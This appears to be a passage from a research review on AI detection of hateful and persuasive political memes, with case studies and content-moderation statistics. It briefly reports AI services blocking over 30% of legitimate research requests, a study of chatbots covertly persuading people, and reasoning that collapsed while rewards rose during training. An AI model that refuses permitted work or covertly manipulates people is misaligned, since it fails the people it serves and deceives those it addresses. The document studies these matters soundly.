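But the second model can't check anything the description leaves out. If the first model describes the ferry photograph as "people leaving a boat", it omits the suitcases, which are the clue that these people have come to stay. The first model would have to pick out the details that matter, which is much of the original problem. Chung and colleagues found that even long captions seldom included every detail an image's argument depended on. Asking for the people, objects, symbols and setting separately should help, but a longer list also gives the second model more details it might treat as suspicious.

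Keeping the picture avoids part of this loss. *IntMeme*, the system in *Demystifying Hateful Content* (2025), combines the meme with a written interpretation of it before classifying. *Bridging Modalities for Hate Speech Detection in Memes*, by Hassan, Migaev and colleagues, describes an entry that ranked first in three of four tracks of a 2025 contest on multilingual hateful memes. The entry combined a text-only classifier with systems that used the image.

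### Is the explanation the reason for the verdict?

The MemeXplain models write the label before the explanation, so the explanation cannot affect the label, however fluent it is. It is a justification, much like the ones GPT-4o wrote for the training data when it already had the correct label.

Reasoning written before a verdict can influence it, but most verdicts on ArMeme evidently didn't depend on the written reasoning. During reinforcement learning, the models' reasoning became shorter and sometimes empty while their rewards kept rising. Kmainasi and colleagues fixed this by rewarding a minimum length. A version whose supervised training had used empty reasoning blocks reached 72.8% accuracy after reinforcement learning, compared with 72.6% for the version with full reasoning, although its macro-F1 was slightly lower (0.579 against 0.597).

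Common quality scores don't show whether an explanation is correct or whether it affected the model's verdict. Similarity scores measure only how closely an explanation resembles a reference. Mei and colleagues asked people whether each explanation supported the model's verdict. The raters said yes for every ExPO-HM output in the sample, but an explanation can also support a wrong verdict, and the same raters gave the explanations only 2.2 out of 4 for helpfulness. The model's confidence after explaining doesn't show that the explanation made a difference either, because the model still has the meme as input and might have been equally confident without the explanation.

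A better test changes the model's input or its reasoning and checks whether the verdict changes too. If the model says the ferry meme is hostile because it presents the families as thieves, a tester can put the same caption over an empty street. If the verdict stays the same, the stated reason wasn't the real one. A tester can also swap in reasoning from another meme and ask for the verdict again. Zhao and colleagues did something similar when they withheld their emotion tag from the trained model. The score fell by 1.4 points, so the model was using the tag at least a little. Another option is to trace the influence of individual words, as Andrushko and colleagues did with Ukrainian memes.

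### New events, languages and templates

A detector has to classify memes newer than the ones it was trained on. *MemeLens* (Shahroor, Kmainasi and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest attempt so far to train one model for many kinds of meme. It combines 38 public datasets covering 20 tasks and nine languages, with about 178,000 training examples, and fine-tunes Qwen3-VL-8B first on labels and then on explanations from GPT-4.1.

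| Model | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, untrained | 55.1% | 0.482 |
| GPT-4.1, untrained for these tasks | 61.2% | 0.533 |
| A separate Qwen3-VL-8B classifier for each dataset | 71.0% | 0.580 |
| MemeLens | 74.1% | 0.625 |

Sharing one model across tasks helped most with humour and sarcasm, where macro-F1 rose from 0.46 with separate classifiers to 0.63. For misinformation, a group that includes propaganda, it rose from 0.60 to 0.67. Scores rose from 0.461 to 0.663 for Romanian and from 0.661 to 0.796 for Spanish, but fell from 0.666 to 0.613 for Arabic and fell slightly for Hindi and Russian.

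Shahroor and colleagues also trained a model on Hateful Memes alone and tested it on the whole collection. Its macro-F1 was 0.495, barely above the untrained model's 0.482. Some of this failure is unsurprising, since learning to spot hate may not help a model detect sarcasm, but the result is still a reason not to expect one dataset to teach a general understanding of memes.

MemeLens was tested on examples from the same 38 datasets it was trained on, so these results don't show that it can handle unfamiliar memes. A random split can put the same joke template, politician or news event in both the training and test sets. A stricter test would exclude from training a whole language, all memes that use a certain template, or everything after a certain date. *Beyond the Literal* doesn't show that its method can handle unfamiliar memes either. Its memes come mostly from English-language Reddit,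 and Zhao and colleagues say they haven't verified the method outside Western internet culture.

Wu and colleagues tested on other datasets after training on simulated intents, with mixed results. The extra training on unlabelled memes also suggests that the source of the data matters. For ArMeme, Kmainasi and colleagues collected new memes from the same kinds of Arabic social media and labelled them with the model's own majority answer, and macro-F1 rose. For Hateful Memes, they took the unlabelled memes from other English datasets, and the share of hateful memes that the model caught fell from 72.9% to 64.4%. Accuracy hardly changed, because the model also flagged fewer harmless memes. Kmainasi and colleagues attribute the drop to the mismatch between datasets, and note that majority voting can reinforce the more common answer in a yes-or-no task.

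Some new memes depend on very recent events, so a model can't learn to interpret them from old memes, however many it trains on. *Learn Before You Judge* (2026) describes a method that teaches a model background knowledge before it classifies memes. On three hateful-meme benchmarks, the method outperforms both direct detection and explaining the meme before classifying it. Knowledge stored in a model still goes out of date, so a detector for memes about breaking events would also need to look up current information.

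### Where to start

For someone building a detector, the results suggest this order of work:

1. Collect recent memes from the place where the detector will run, together with their posts. Include plenty of ordinary jokes, and set the newest memes aside for testing.
2. Try a strong general model with full labelling guidelines. Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat every trained open model at stating a poster's intent. Check for refusals, though: Mei and colleagues left out OpenAI's reasoning models because the service blocked over 30% of their requests.
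3. Try having one model describe the meme and another decide. This needs no training, and the descriptions show where the first model misreads pictures.
4. If that isn't good enough and several thousand labelled memes are available, train an open model on the labels alone. QCRI's *MemeLens-VLM*, the public version of MemeLens, is a possible starting point.
5. Add explanations if reviewers will use them, after the model has learned the labels. Leave reinforcement learning until last, and watch how many of the rare, harmful memes the model still catches as its average score rises.

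## Political images and memes as test cases

Journalists and investigators often find out who posted a political image, who saw it, and how the poster responded to criticism. Benchmark items seldom include that information, so real political images help us check what a detector could learn from the picture alone. For each image, we can ask what it shows, what it implies, who posted it and for whom, and which test would reveal a problem.

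### Russian memes in the 2016 election

In October 2016, a Facebook page called Army of Jesus promoted a picture of Jesus and Satan arm-wrestling. In the caption, Satan says that Hillary Clinton wins if he wins, and Jesus replies, "Not if I can help it!" Viewers could press "Like" to help Jesus. The meme implies that a vote for Clinton is a vote for evil.

The page belonged to the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg that ran thousands of fake accounts, but it looked like the work of American Christians. In 2018, Democrats on the House Intelligence Committee published about 3,500 of the agency's Facebook ads, with payment and targeting data. The agency paid for this ad in roubles and aimed it at people interested in Christianity and conservative commentators. It got 71 views and 14 clicks. The agency's unpaid posts reached far more people. Robert Mueller's 2019 report on Russian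 interference cites Facebook's estimate that the agency's accounts reached up to 126 million people.

A forgery check doesn't help here because nobody mistakes the picture for a photograph, and a claim about whom Satan supports can't be fact-checked. A model asked about intent might correctly answer that the author wants people to vote against Clinton, but wrongly identify the author as a conservative Christian. The deception lay in the account's identity, which only outside evidence such as the payment records could expose. This is also true of much of the agency's other material. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2019 that the agency targeted African Americans more than any other group, and many of the posts aimed at them would have been unremarkable coming from a real activist.

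### An altered arrest photograph

In January 2026, US Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem's account posted a photograph of the arrest of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer. The official White House account then posted a realistic altered version that showed Levy Armstrong crying. When people objected, a White House communications official wrote that the "memes will continue", as the Associated Press reported in *The White House vows 'the memes will continue'* (2026).

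The altered picture implies that Levy Armstrong broke down during her arrest, and perhaps that the administration's opponents are weak. Authenticity tests exist for cases like this one. A forgery detector might find the edit, and anyone could see it by comparing the picture with the version on Noem's account.

Detecting the edit doesn't show what the White House intended, though. Zach Henry, a Republican consultant who generally praised the White House's social media work, said people who spend their lives online would recognise a meme instantly, while grandparents might not and would ask their families about it "because it looks real". On his account, the picture spreads partly because some viewers are unsure whether it is real.

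### The guest who won't leave

Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, lost his Ohio seat in the US Senate in 2024 and ran again in 2026 against the Republican Jon Husted. In April 2026, a Republican super PAC (a group that raises and spends money on elections separately from the candidates) released an ad with an artificial but very lifelike Brown. *Secret weapon or 'slopaganda'?* (Shuham, 2026) describes him stabbing at a half-eaten cake and slipping a noisemaker into his pocket as a birthday party ends. A woman complains to her husband that Brown won't leave, and a narrator says, "Party's over, Sherrod."

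The ad makes a recognisable argument:

- Premise: a guest who stays after the party has ended is a nuisance.
- Premise: Ohio has already voted Brown out, and he is back.
- Conclusion: Ohio should turn him away.

A viewer can reject this argument without knowing how the super PAC made the video, because losing an election doesn't make someone unfit to run in the next one. Brown's spokesperson objected to "false advertisements with fake images", which is a fair complaint about the medium but doesn't address the argument.

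The ad also makes Brown look greedy and a little dishonest without offering evidence for either. An authenticity check would miss that too, since a cartoon of him pocketing the noisemaker could give the same impression.

### A real photograph and a false story

In June 2018, John Moore photographed a crying Honduran girl, not quite two years old, as a Border Patrol agent searched her mother in Texas. The Trump administration was then separating migrant children from their parents, and the photograph became a symbol of that policy. *Time* magazine's cover showed a cutout of the girl facing Donald Trump, with the words "Welcome to America."

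*The Washington Post* and other outlets then reported, citing the girl's father and Honduran officials, that agents had not separated her from her mother. *Time* corrected an online story that had described agents carrying her away screaming. Its editor stood by the cover, saying the photograph had become the most visible symbol of the debate.

The photograph was authentic, and Moore's own caption accurately described the girl crying as agents searched and detained her mother. Other people attached a false story to the photograph. The case is awkward because the government was in fact separating thousands of other families. A model that called the image deceptive would be right about this child, but it would mislead people if it left them thinking that the separations hadn't happened. If it inferred that *Time* set out to deceive, it would probably be wrong, because the correction suggests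 a mistake.

### What each check would catch

The technique labels in the table are what annotators would probably choose from the list of 22.

| Check | Arm-wrestling meme | Altered arrest photograph | Party-guest ad | Crying girl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgery or AI detection | No help | Reveals the false tears | Reveals only that the scene is artificial | No help |
| Fact-check | No claim to check | The original shows no tears | The party never happened, which viewers can guess | The girl stayed with her mother |
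| AI label | Does not apply | Useful warning | Little new information | Does not apply |
| Technique label | Smears | Smears | Smears | Appeal to strong emotions |
| Intent, judged from the image alone | Right aim, wrong author | Mockery, deception or both | Clear: to keep Brown out | Likely to mistake an error for deceit |

The label "smears" correctly describes a foreign agency's disguised meme, a government's doctored photograph and a fairly conventional attack ad. Because it applies to all three, a platform or a voter can't use it to determine which of them is dishonest.

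The party-guest ad about Brown is the only one of the four whose intent is plain from the image, and its authenticity matters least. If every viewer knew who made each image and how, the altered photograph would no longer be evidence that Levy Armstrong wept, though it might still humiliate her. The arm-wrestling meme would no longer appear to come from fellow Christians. The party-guest ad would lose almost nothing, because its point never depended on Brown having been at a party.

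Other propaganda is even more openly invented. *Slopaganda Comes of Age* (Al Yafai, 2026) describes AI-animated videos that circulated during the 2026 war between the United States and Iran. In one, a Lego version of Trump gambles in a casino and then drifts over a graveyard of sunken American ships, while a rap taunts him about sacrificing soldiers. People sympathetic to Iran's government made some of these videos, which drew millions of views. The videos present the United States as reckless and beaten, and a detector that only labeled them "AI-generated" would miss that message.

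Some viewers don't treat authenticity as the main issue, even when the footage looks real. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) classified comments on political footage from Sudan. Its trust labels had to cover reactions to the narrative as well as the footage, and one label was for commenters who thought it didn't matter whether the footage was fake.

An AI label can also be accurate and still leave out what viewers most need to know. The National Republican Senatorial Committee made an ad in which an AI-generated version of James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, reads his own old tweets aloud. The tweets are real, but the ad adds invented remarks between them, such as "this one is touching". The ad carries a faint "AI generated" watermark, but a viewer who notices it still can't tell which words Talarico wrote. A more useful label would identify the posts as genuine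 and the comments as invented.

### Satire, campaigning and the joke as a defence

The opposing view is that most of this is ordinary politics with new tools. American campaign ads were never restrained. In 1964, Lyndon Johnson's campaign showed a little girl picking petals from a flower, then a nuclear explosion, implying that Barry Goldwater might start a nuclear war. *How Political Ads Became More Bizarre Than Ever* (Rahmanan, 2026) also quotes the political scientist Erika Franklin Fowler, who says that pure attacks make up about the same share of ads as in past elections, or slightly less.

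Political memes are used across parties and countries. Joe Biden's White House embraced a meme that gave him lasers for eyes, which suggested strength at a time when voters worried about his age. Trump has posted a video of himself as a superhero who builds a border wall with a magic ring. Both examples, reported in ABC News' *With AI memes, Trump promotes mythical version of himself* (2026), work in much the same way. *The Meme Is the Message* (2024) notes that Kamala Harris's official campaign account adopted memes, and that political scientists considered memes a possible explanation for the high youth turnout in Britain's 2017 election. In India's 2024 campaign, AI videos parodied Prime Minister Narendra Modi and recreated dead politicians.

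A researcher analysed about 69,000 AI-generated posts from 5,000 accounts during Germany's 2025 election campaign. ZeMKI, a media research centre in Bremen, says the far-right AfD has been particularly quick to take advantage of AI, but AfD accounts posted 7% of the posts, according to the centre's *Right-Wing AI-Generated Content in Politics and Election Campaigns* (2026).

This view seems right about most political memes. A detector that treated exaggeration or mockery as a warning sign would flag much legitimate speech. It would also be biased if it flagged memes that show one party's politicians as superheroes but not memes that give the other party's politicians laser eyes. Matched pairs like these would test a detector's fairness well.

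However, calling something a joke doesn't show that it was only a joke. The White House had already posted many cartoonish images that nobody could take literally. David Rand, who co-wrote the study of misleading vaccine links, told the Associated Press that calling the arrest picture a meme looked like an attempt to group it with those images and shield it from criticism. The defence works for the cartoons because their humour doesn't depend on anyone believing them. The arrest picture mocks her for crying, so it works best on people who think she did.

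The same consideration helps with less clear cases. The campaign of Dan Patrick, the Republican lieutenant governor of Texas, posted a convincing fake video of his opponent, Vikki Goodwin, at a football game, cheering for a "happiness tax". Goodwin filed a police report, and Patrick's spokesperson called the videos parodies. The absurd tax and an oddly shaped football field support that description. But the fake Goodwin also cheers for taxes on soda and brisket, and someone who watched only those seconds might believe she had proposed them.

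People who post an image can also deny what it means. In April 2026, Trump posted an AI image of himself in a white robe and red sash, holding an orb of light in one hand and reaching towards a man's forehead with the other. Many Christian supporters were appalled that he had portrayed himself as Jesus. The post was removed, and Trump said he had thought it showed him as a doctor. An image with no explicit claim leaves room for such denials, just as someone who posts the ferry meme can say "it's only a reminder". The robe and the conventions of Christian art make Trump's denial hard to believe, and a VLM that recognizes those conventions could explain why.

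How people respond to correction after posting an image is better evidence of their intent. The White House kept defending the altered photograph after the original had shown it to be false, which makes an innocent mistake unlikely. But this doesn't prove that anyone wanted to fool viewers, since the staff may not have cared whether people believed it.

### AI-made ads in the 2026 midterms

The best counts of AI-made political advertising come from the Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks American election ads. It found less than $50,000 of spending on such ads in the 2024 elections. *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (May 2026), its first count for 2026, reported at least $19.7 million. *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (September 2026) reported four times as much.

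| Count | AI-made ads | Spending on them | Without an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May 2026 | 33 | $19.7 million | Not reported |
| 4 September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 69% of ads, 78% of spending |
| Up to 11 October | 220 | Over $137 million | 73% of ads |
| After the election | Not reported | $187 million | Not reported |

*Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) contains the October figures. The post-election total comes from *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026), which cites the journalism organisation Poynter. Republican candidates and groups accounted for 81% of the ads in October and Democratic ones for 12%.

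The researchers call their totals an undercount. They found the ads through disclaimers, news reports and their own viewing, so they probably missed many with inconspicuous uses of AI. This method probably also makes disclosure look more common than it is, because ads with disclaimers are easier to find.

A missing disclaimer doesn't show that an ad is deceptive. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, points out that the uses of AI range from replacing stock footage of a handshake to imitating a candidate. An undisclosed AI-made handshake misleads nobody about anything important, but the counts don't separate these uses. A breakdown would be more informative than the total. Voters do distinguish between the uses. In a survey that Greenwood describes, 95% of likely voters said it was unacceptable to make an AI video of an opponent saying something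 the opponent never said.

Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, collected text and images from the websites, X accounts and emails of candidates for US office between 2023 and 2025. Their list has 12,977 candidates, but they found campaign websites for only 8,171 and X accounts for only 4,246. Detectable AI content rose significantly over the period, and campaigns rarely disclosed it. Challengers produced more of it than incumbents, which fits the idea that cheap production helps candidates with less money and fewer staff. However, the software that detects AI text and images makes errors, so the exact amounts are uncertain.

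### How much these images change minds

Campaigns spend money on political ads because they expect them to be useful, but a single ad changes few votes. The political scientist Alexander Coppock told Newsweek that in experiments, seeing one ad shifts vote choice by an average of 0.7 or 0.8 percentage points immediately afterwards. In the largest set of such experiments, published in 2020, Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck ran 59 experiments that randomly assigned about 34,000 Americans to watch ads from the 2016 campaign or an unrelated ad. The effects were small regardless of who made the ad or who watched it.

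Field experiments, which measure votes in real campaigns, give even less reason to expect large effects. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined the results of 49 in 2018 and concluded that the best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on general-election votes is zero.

Coppock adds that the ads in these experiments produced very different emotional reactions, which did not correlate with how well the ads changed minds. Michael Franz, a director of the Wesleyan Media Project, took the opposite view of the ad about Brown, saying that persuasion often depends on an ad's emotional impact. The experiments are better evidence than an impression of one ad, and they suggest that a detector shouldn't treat "appeal to strong emotions" as a sign that an image will be influential.

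Research on the Russian campaign has also mostly found no measurable effect. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) linked surveys of almost 1,500 Americans, taken before and after the 2016 election, to the posts in their Twitter feeds. One per cent of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to Russian accounts, and most of them were already strong Republicans. People who saw more of the posts didn't change their attitudes or votes measurably more than others. The study wasn't a randomised experiment, and it covered only Twitter, whereas many of the agency's memes appeared on Facebook and Instagram.

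Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues (2021) ran two experiments in which 7,609 Americans saw political messages as video or text. Video made people more likely to believe that the events described had taken place, but it was only slightly more persuasive than text about the politics.

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested whether a warning eliminates a deepfake's influence on viewers. In their second experiment, 275 Americans watched a video of a fictional official, John Carter, apparently admitting to taking a bribe. Some saw a real recording of an actor, and some saw a deepfake with another actor's face. A control group saw the real recording with noise covering the incriminating words. A general warning told participants only that deepfakes exist, while a specific one told them that this video was a deepfake.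 Participants then answered on a scale from −3 (definitely not) to 3 (definitely yes).

| Video and warning | Is he guilty? | Is the video a deepfake? |
|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.29 | 0.00 |
| Deepfake, no warning | 2.14 | 0.27 |
| Deepfake, general warning | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| Deepfake, specific warning | 0.62 | 1.88 |
| Real, no warning | 2.18 | 0.33 |
| Real, general warning | 1.49 | −0.18 |
| Real, specific (false) warning | 1.29 | 0.97 |

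Without a warning, the deepfake raised the guilt score by 2.43 points over the control. With the specific warning, the rise was 0.91 points, so more than a third of the effect remained. This difference was moderate (d = 0.60), with a wide margin of error because each group had only 34 to 48 people. It was larger in the first experiment, which had 175 people (d = 0.96).

The general warning reduced the guilt score almost as much as the specific one, although it didn't make people more likely to think this video was fake. It also made them less sure of Carter's guilt when the recording was real. General warnings seem to work by making people doubt video in general, which is harmful when the video is real.

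These results don't show that voters would ignore a label on a real ad. Carter exists only in the experiment, and the video was nearly all that participants knew about him, whereas Ohio voters had known Brown for decades. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that some participants may have treated the video as a clue to the story they were meant to judge. Still, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* reports two further experiments in which a specific warning only partly reduced a deepfake's effect on judgements of guilt.

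Labels have even less effect when the message makes an argument than when it presents evidence of an event. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), participants (1,500 were planned) read policy messages labelled as written by an AI, labelled as written by a human, or not labelled. The AI label didn't make the messages less persuasive. This makes sense, since the strength of an argument for importing cheaper drugs doesn't depend on who wrote it. The messages were text, but the same reasoning applies to the party-guest ad.

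A label may also fail to change a viewer's emotional response. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) recorded brain activity while people looked at faces with and without accurate labels. The labels affected signals linked to categorising and evaluating a face, but not a later signal linked to emotion. This evidence is only suggestive because the study measured reactions to faces, not political persuasion.

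Small effects could add up if people see many such images, as they did with the misleading vaccine stories. But repetition doesn't guarantee this. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a field experiment with chatbots, found little change in people's views even after two months of covert attempts to persuade them.

None of these experiments compared an openly artificial attack ad with the same attack in another form. Researchers could show some voters the ad about Brown, others a cartoon with the same script, and others a plain sentence saying that he should have retired, then ask all three groups about him a week later. If the lifelike ad were no more persuasive than the cartoon, its realism would matter much less than its argument.

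## Using detectors in content moderation

None of the big platforms bans persuasion as such. Their rules cover narrower things, such as hate, fraud, false voting information and some manipulated media. A moderator who works out that the ferry meme was made to turn a town against newcomers still has to find a rule that it breaks.

### What platforms prohibit

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, defines hateful conduct as a direct attack on people because of characteristics such as race, religion or nationality. Its *Hateful Conduct* policy covers attacks in "written or visual form" and sorts them into two tiers. Tier 1 includes comparing a group to animals or calling its members violent criminals. Tier 2 includes milder insults, such as allegations of "basic criminality". The policy protects people targeted for being migrants or refugees only from Tier 1 attacks.

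The ferry meme implies that the newcomers are thieves, which sounds like basic criminality (an earlier version of the policy listed "thieves" under Tier 1). The meme would break the rule if it targets them for their nationality or ethnicity, but probably not if it targets them as migrants. A model could therefore identify the meme's whole argument and still be unable to determine whether Meta prohibits it. YouTube's *Hate speech policy* includes immigration status among its protected attributes, so YouTube might treat the same insinuation in a video differently.

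Platforms are more cautious about banning falsehood. Meta says in its *Misinformation* policy that it could not enforce a general ban because it lacks perfect access to information. It does remove false claims about who may vote and about when, where and how to vote. It may label a realistic image that was digitally created or altered if the image creates a particularly high risk of deceiving the public about something important. Meta also prohibits fraud and fake accounts, and the ban on fake accounts is the rule that best fits the Russian arm-wrestling meme. TikTok's *Misinformation* policy for advertising applies to harmful falsehoods "regardless of intent".

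Intent matters more in the exceptions to Meta's rules on hateful speech. Meta lets people repeat such speech to condemn it or report on it, so a teacher can repost a hateful meme as a warning. It also allows satire that mocks the hateful element. But Meta may remove a post if the reason for repeating the speech is unclear. Researchers mostly build intent detectors to catch bad posts, but under these rules a reliable detector would be at least as useful for deciding which posts to leave up.

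### Memes before the Oversight Board

The Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta set up and funds, reviews some of the company's moderation decisions. One of its early cases concerned a well-known cartoon in which a sweating character can't decide which of two buttons to press. A Facebook user had replaced the character's face with a Turkish flag and labelled the buttons "The Armenian Genocide is a lie" and "The Armenians were terrorists that deserved it."

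Facebook removed the meme as hate speech. Facebook's *Oversight Board Selects Case on a Comment Related to the Armenian People* (2021) explained that the company did not allow hate speech "even in the context of satire". The Oversight Board overturned the decision. The Post Millennial reported that the Board's members thought the user was condemning the Turkish government for both denying and justifying the Armenian genocide. The Board also asked Facebook to publish its satire exception.

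Both buttons in this meme carry hateful statements, but the meme as a whole criticizes people who hold those views. In the ferry meme, harmless parts combine into a smear. A detector that scores only the words would wrongly flag this meme and miss the smear in the ferry meme.

Meta mistakenly removed more satire in later cases. In 2024, Facebook took down a poster for the film *Dumb and Dumber* with the faces of Kamala Harris and Tim Walz on it (BizPac Review, 2024). The Oversight Board's *Elon Musk Satire* (2024) concerns an invented social media thread that Instagram removed under its rules on dangerous individuals and organisations.

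Meta has also left up posts that broke its rules. Meta's *Reported AI-Generated Image of Jewish Man With the Devil* (2026) describes a picture of a Jewish man laughing with the devil, with a caption that accused Jewish people of blackmailing politicians. Meta removed the post only after the Oversight Board raised the case. In *Stop "Algospeak" Including Emojis Used for Hate Speech*, the Board overruled Meta's decision to keep up two posts that used emojis as code, and told Meta to audit the training data of its automated systems.

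The reason to remove a fake image may be its message rather than the fakery. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026), the Oversight Board ordered the removal of a deepfake because it contained hate speech against refugees. Constantin (2026) reports in *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate* that the Board ruled on a deepfake of a Muslim campaigner at the same time and made nine recommendations.

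The Board chooses its cases, so they can't tell us how often Meta makes either kind of mistake.

### Why most flags can be wrong

When few posts break a rule, a detector can find nearly all of those that do and still be wrong about most of the posts it flags. In the test of whether images support their messages, GPT-5 recognised 98.9% of the persuasive images and wrongly flagged 44% of the others. If a detector with these rates screened 10,000 posts, of which 500 (5%) broke a rule, it would catch about 494 of them but also flag 4,180 of the 9,500 harmless posts, so only about 11% of its flags would be right.

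The rates come from a different task, so this is an illustration and not an estimate of how GPT-5 would do as a moderator. In general, if a share $\pi$ of posts break the rule, and the detector has recall $R$ and false-alarm rate $f$, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi) f}.$$

In the original test, about 32% of the images were persuasive and GPT-5's precision was 51%. The fall to 11% comes entirely from making persuasive images rarer.

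A platform can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before it flags a post. The table shows precision at three settings, assuming, as before, that the model's internal scores form two bell curves.

| Share of posts that break the rule | Lenient: catches 98.9%, wrongly flags 44% | Middle: catches 88.8%, wrongly flags 11.2% | Strict: catches 54%, wrongly flags 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36% | 66% | 93% |
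| 5% | 11% | 29% | 74% |
| 1% | 2% | 7% | 35% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 5% |

At 5%, about three in four of the strict setting's flags are correct, but it misses nearly half of the targets. Its figures are also the least certain, because they depend on the far ends of the curves, where a test with 562 pairs has very little data.

The bottom row may be the most realistic for a detector that screens everything. In 2022, Facebook estimated that hate speech made up about 2 in every 10,000 content views on its site. This figure counts views rather than posts and excludes content Facebook had already removed, but it suggests how rare the targets can be. Platforms can raise the share of targets among the posts they screen by running the detector only on posts that users have reported, since more of those probably break a rule.

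### What hateful memes show

Researchers have used hateful memes longer than any other material to test whether models can detect implied meaning. On the Hateful Memes benchmark, the best models' accuracy has risen from about 69% in 2020 to close to the human accuracy of 85%. Kmainasi and colleagues reached 82.0% in June 2026, and *Learn Before You Judge* reported 83.5% in September.

The September method imitates the way human annotators train. For each training meme, an AI agent looks up background on Wikipedia and another writes notes on what the words convey, what the picture convey​s and what they mean together. The model first learns from these notes, then learns to answer "yes" or "no", and finally practises on the memes it was least sure about. The researchers tested the stages separately on Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

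| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 63.4% |
| Background notes only | 74.7% |
| Yes-or-no answers only | 75.6% |
| Notes, then answers | 81.9% |
| All three stages | 83.5% |

Teaching a model the background first raised its score by about six points over ordinary training alone. This fits the South Asian results, where a short note on a meme's cultural context improved every model's explanations.

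Detecting hateful memes still requires both the picture and the words. Kmainasi and colleagues trained some classifiers on the picture alone, which averaged 61.5%, and others on the words alone, which averaged 63.8%. Always answering "not hateful" would have scored 62.5%. GPT-4.1, without training for the task, scored 71.3%, or 74.1% when it reasoned first. Neither study tested the strongest general models of late 2026.

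A detector that scores well on a benchmark can still wrongly flag many harmless memes. The model from June catches 72.9% of hateful memes and passes 87.5% of harmless ones. If 5% of 10,000 memes were hateful, it would flag about 365 of them along with nearly 1,190 harmless ones, so only 23% of its flags would be correct (its precision). Precision might be higher in practice, because the benchmark deliberately includes harmless memes that resemble hateful ones, and most of what people post is easier to judge.

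A second study shows what kinds of mistakes models make. In August 2026, *Beyond Accuracy* examined the answers of four older models to 500 memes, half of them hateful. The best F1 for the hateful class was 0.62, from GPT-4o mini. A detector that flagged every meme would have scored 0.67, so the value of the study lies in its examples:

- LLaVA and Claude 3 Haiku flagged a harmless meme, apparently because it contained the word "Jewish".
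- Qwen2 and Claude 3 Haiku passed a photograph of a distressed immigrant family with the caption "family trip in Mexico".
- GPT-4o mini correctly flagged a racist meme, but objected to a harmless phrase in it and ignored the hateful one.
- LLaVA recognised Nazi soldiers in one meme and flagged it. After the researchers added three example memes to the prompt, it saw only an old photograph of people and passed the meme.

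Much like the ferry meme, the "family trip" meme pairs an innocent caption with a photograph of migrants. The mistake about the word "Jewish" matters for a different reason, because a platform that repeated it would restrict posts by the people its hate policy is supposed to protect.

Giving the model more context doesn't reliably help. *Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?* (2026) tested models on 2,455 memes from X, 4chan and Weibo. Adding the surrounding post did not consistently improve detection, and it often made models worse at naming the kind of hate, though it sometimes improved their explanations. When moderators need the post to understand a meme, they therefore can't assume that a model will make good use of the post.

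### Matching the use to the cost of a mistake

Whether a detector is good enough depends on what happens after it flags a post. Let $p$ be the probability that a flagged post really breaks the rule, $W$ the harm of acting on a harmless post, and $M$ the harm of leaving a bad one alone. Acting does less harm on average when

$$p > \frac{W}{W + M}.$$

If wrongly removing a post is nine times as bad as missing a violation, a platform should remove posts only when the probability of a violation, $p$, is above 90%. If a wrong flag only takes a reviewer a few seconds to check, the platform can flag posts at a much lower probability.

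| Use | Cost of a wrong flag | Sensible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Silences someone, perhaps just before a vote | A specific rule, strong evidence and a quick appeal |
| Reduced reach | Fewer people see the post, and its author may not notice | Tell the author |
| Label | Viewers doubt something true | State a checkable fact, such as the photograph's date |
| Sending to a reviewer | Uses up the reviewer's time | Check a random sample of unflagged posts too |
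| Research on campaigns | Distorts the totals | Label a sample by hand and correct for errors |

Platforms already use several measures short of removal. For example, under its *Integrity and Authenticity* rules, TikTok keeps unverified claims about an election's outcome out of its main recommendation feed.

The lenient detector would be useful for sorting posts, but not for removing them. Reviewers would read 4,674 posts instead of 10,000 and still see 494 of the 500 violations. The 5,326 posts they skipped would contain only about six violations. Meta similarly uses models to screen out posts that it is "highly confident" don't break its rules, according to an NPR report on WYSU's website (2025). Sorting works only if reviewers check each flagged post carefully, which is hard when nine flags in ten are wrong.

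Researchers who study whole campaigns can tolerate many individual errors, provided they know the error rates. If a detector flags a share $q$ of posts, the estimated true share is $(q - f)/(R - f)$. The lenient detector flags 46.7% of posts, which gives

$$\frac{0.467 - 0.44}{0.989 - 0.44} \approx 0.05,$$

the correct answer. But if the researchers believed that the false-alarm rate was 42%, they would get about 8%. They would need to measure the error rates on posts from the campaign itself, and not borrow them from a benchmark.

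Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy more advanced AI systems for enforcement once they consistently did better than its current methods. In early tests, the systems found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta said people would still play a key role in the highest-risk decisions, such as appeals over disabled accounts.

Language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of Meta's review requests by June, according to *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026), which draws on reporting by the *Financial Times*. Meta says the models catch 10% more violations than people do and make 13% fewer mistakes, though some of its employees warned that the change was too fast. The gains may well be real, but mistakes about memes could have risen even if mistakes fell overall.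 Satire often looks like the thing it mocks, so its purpose is usually harder to recognise than that of a scam or solicitation.

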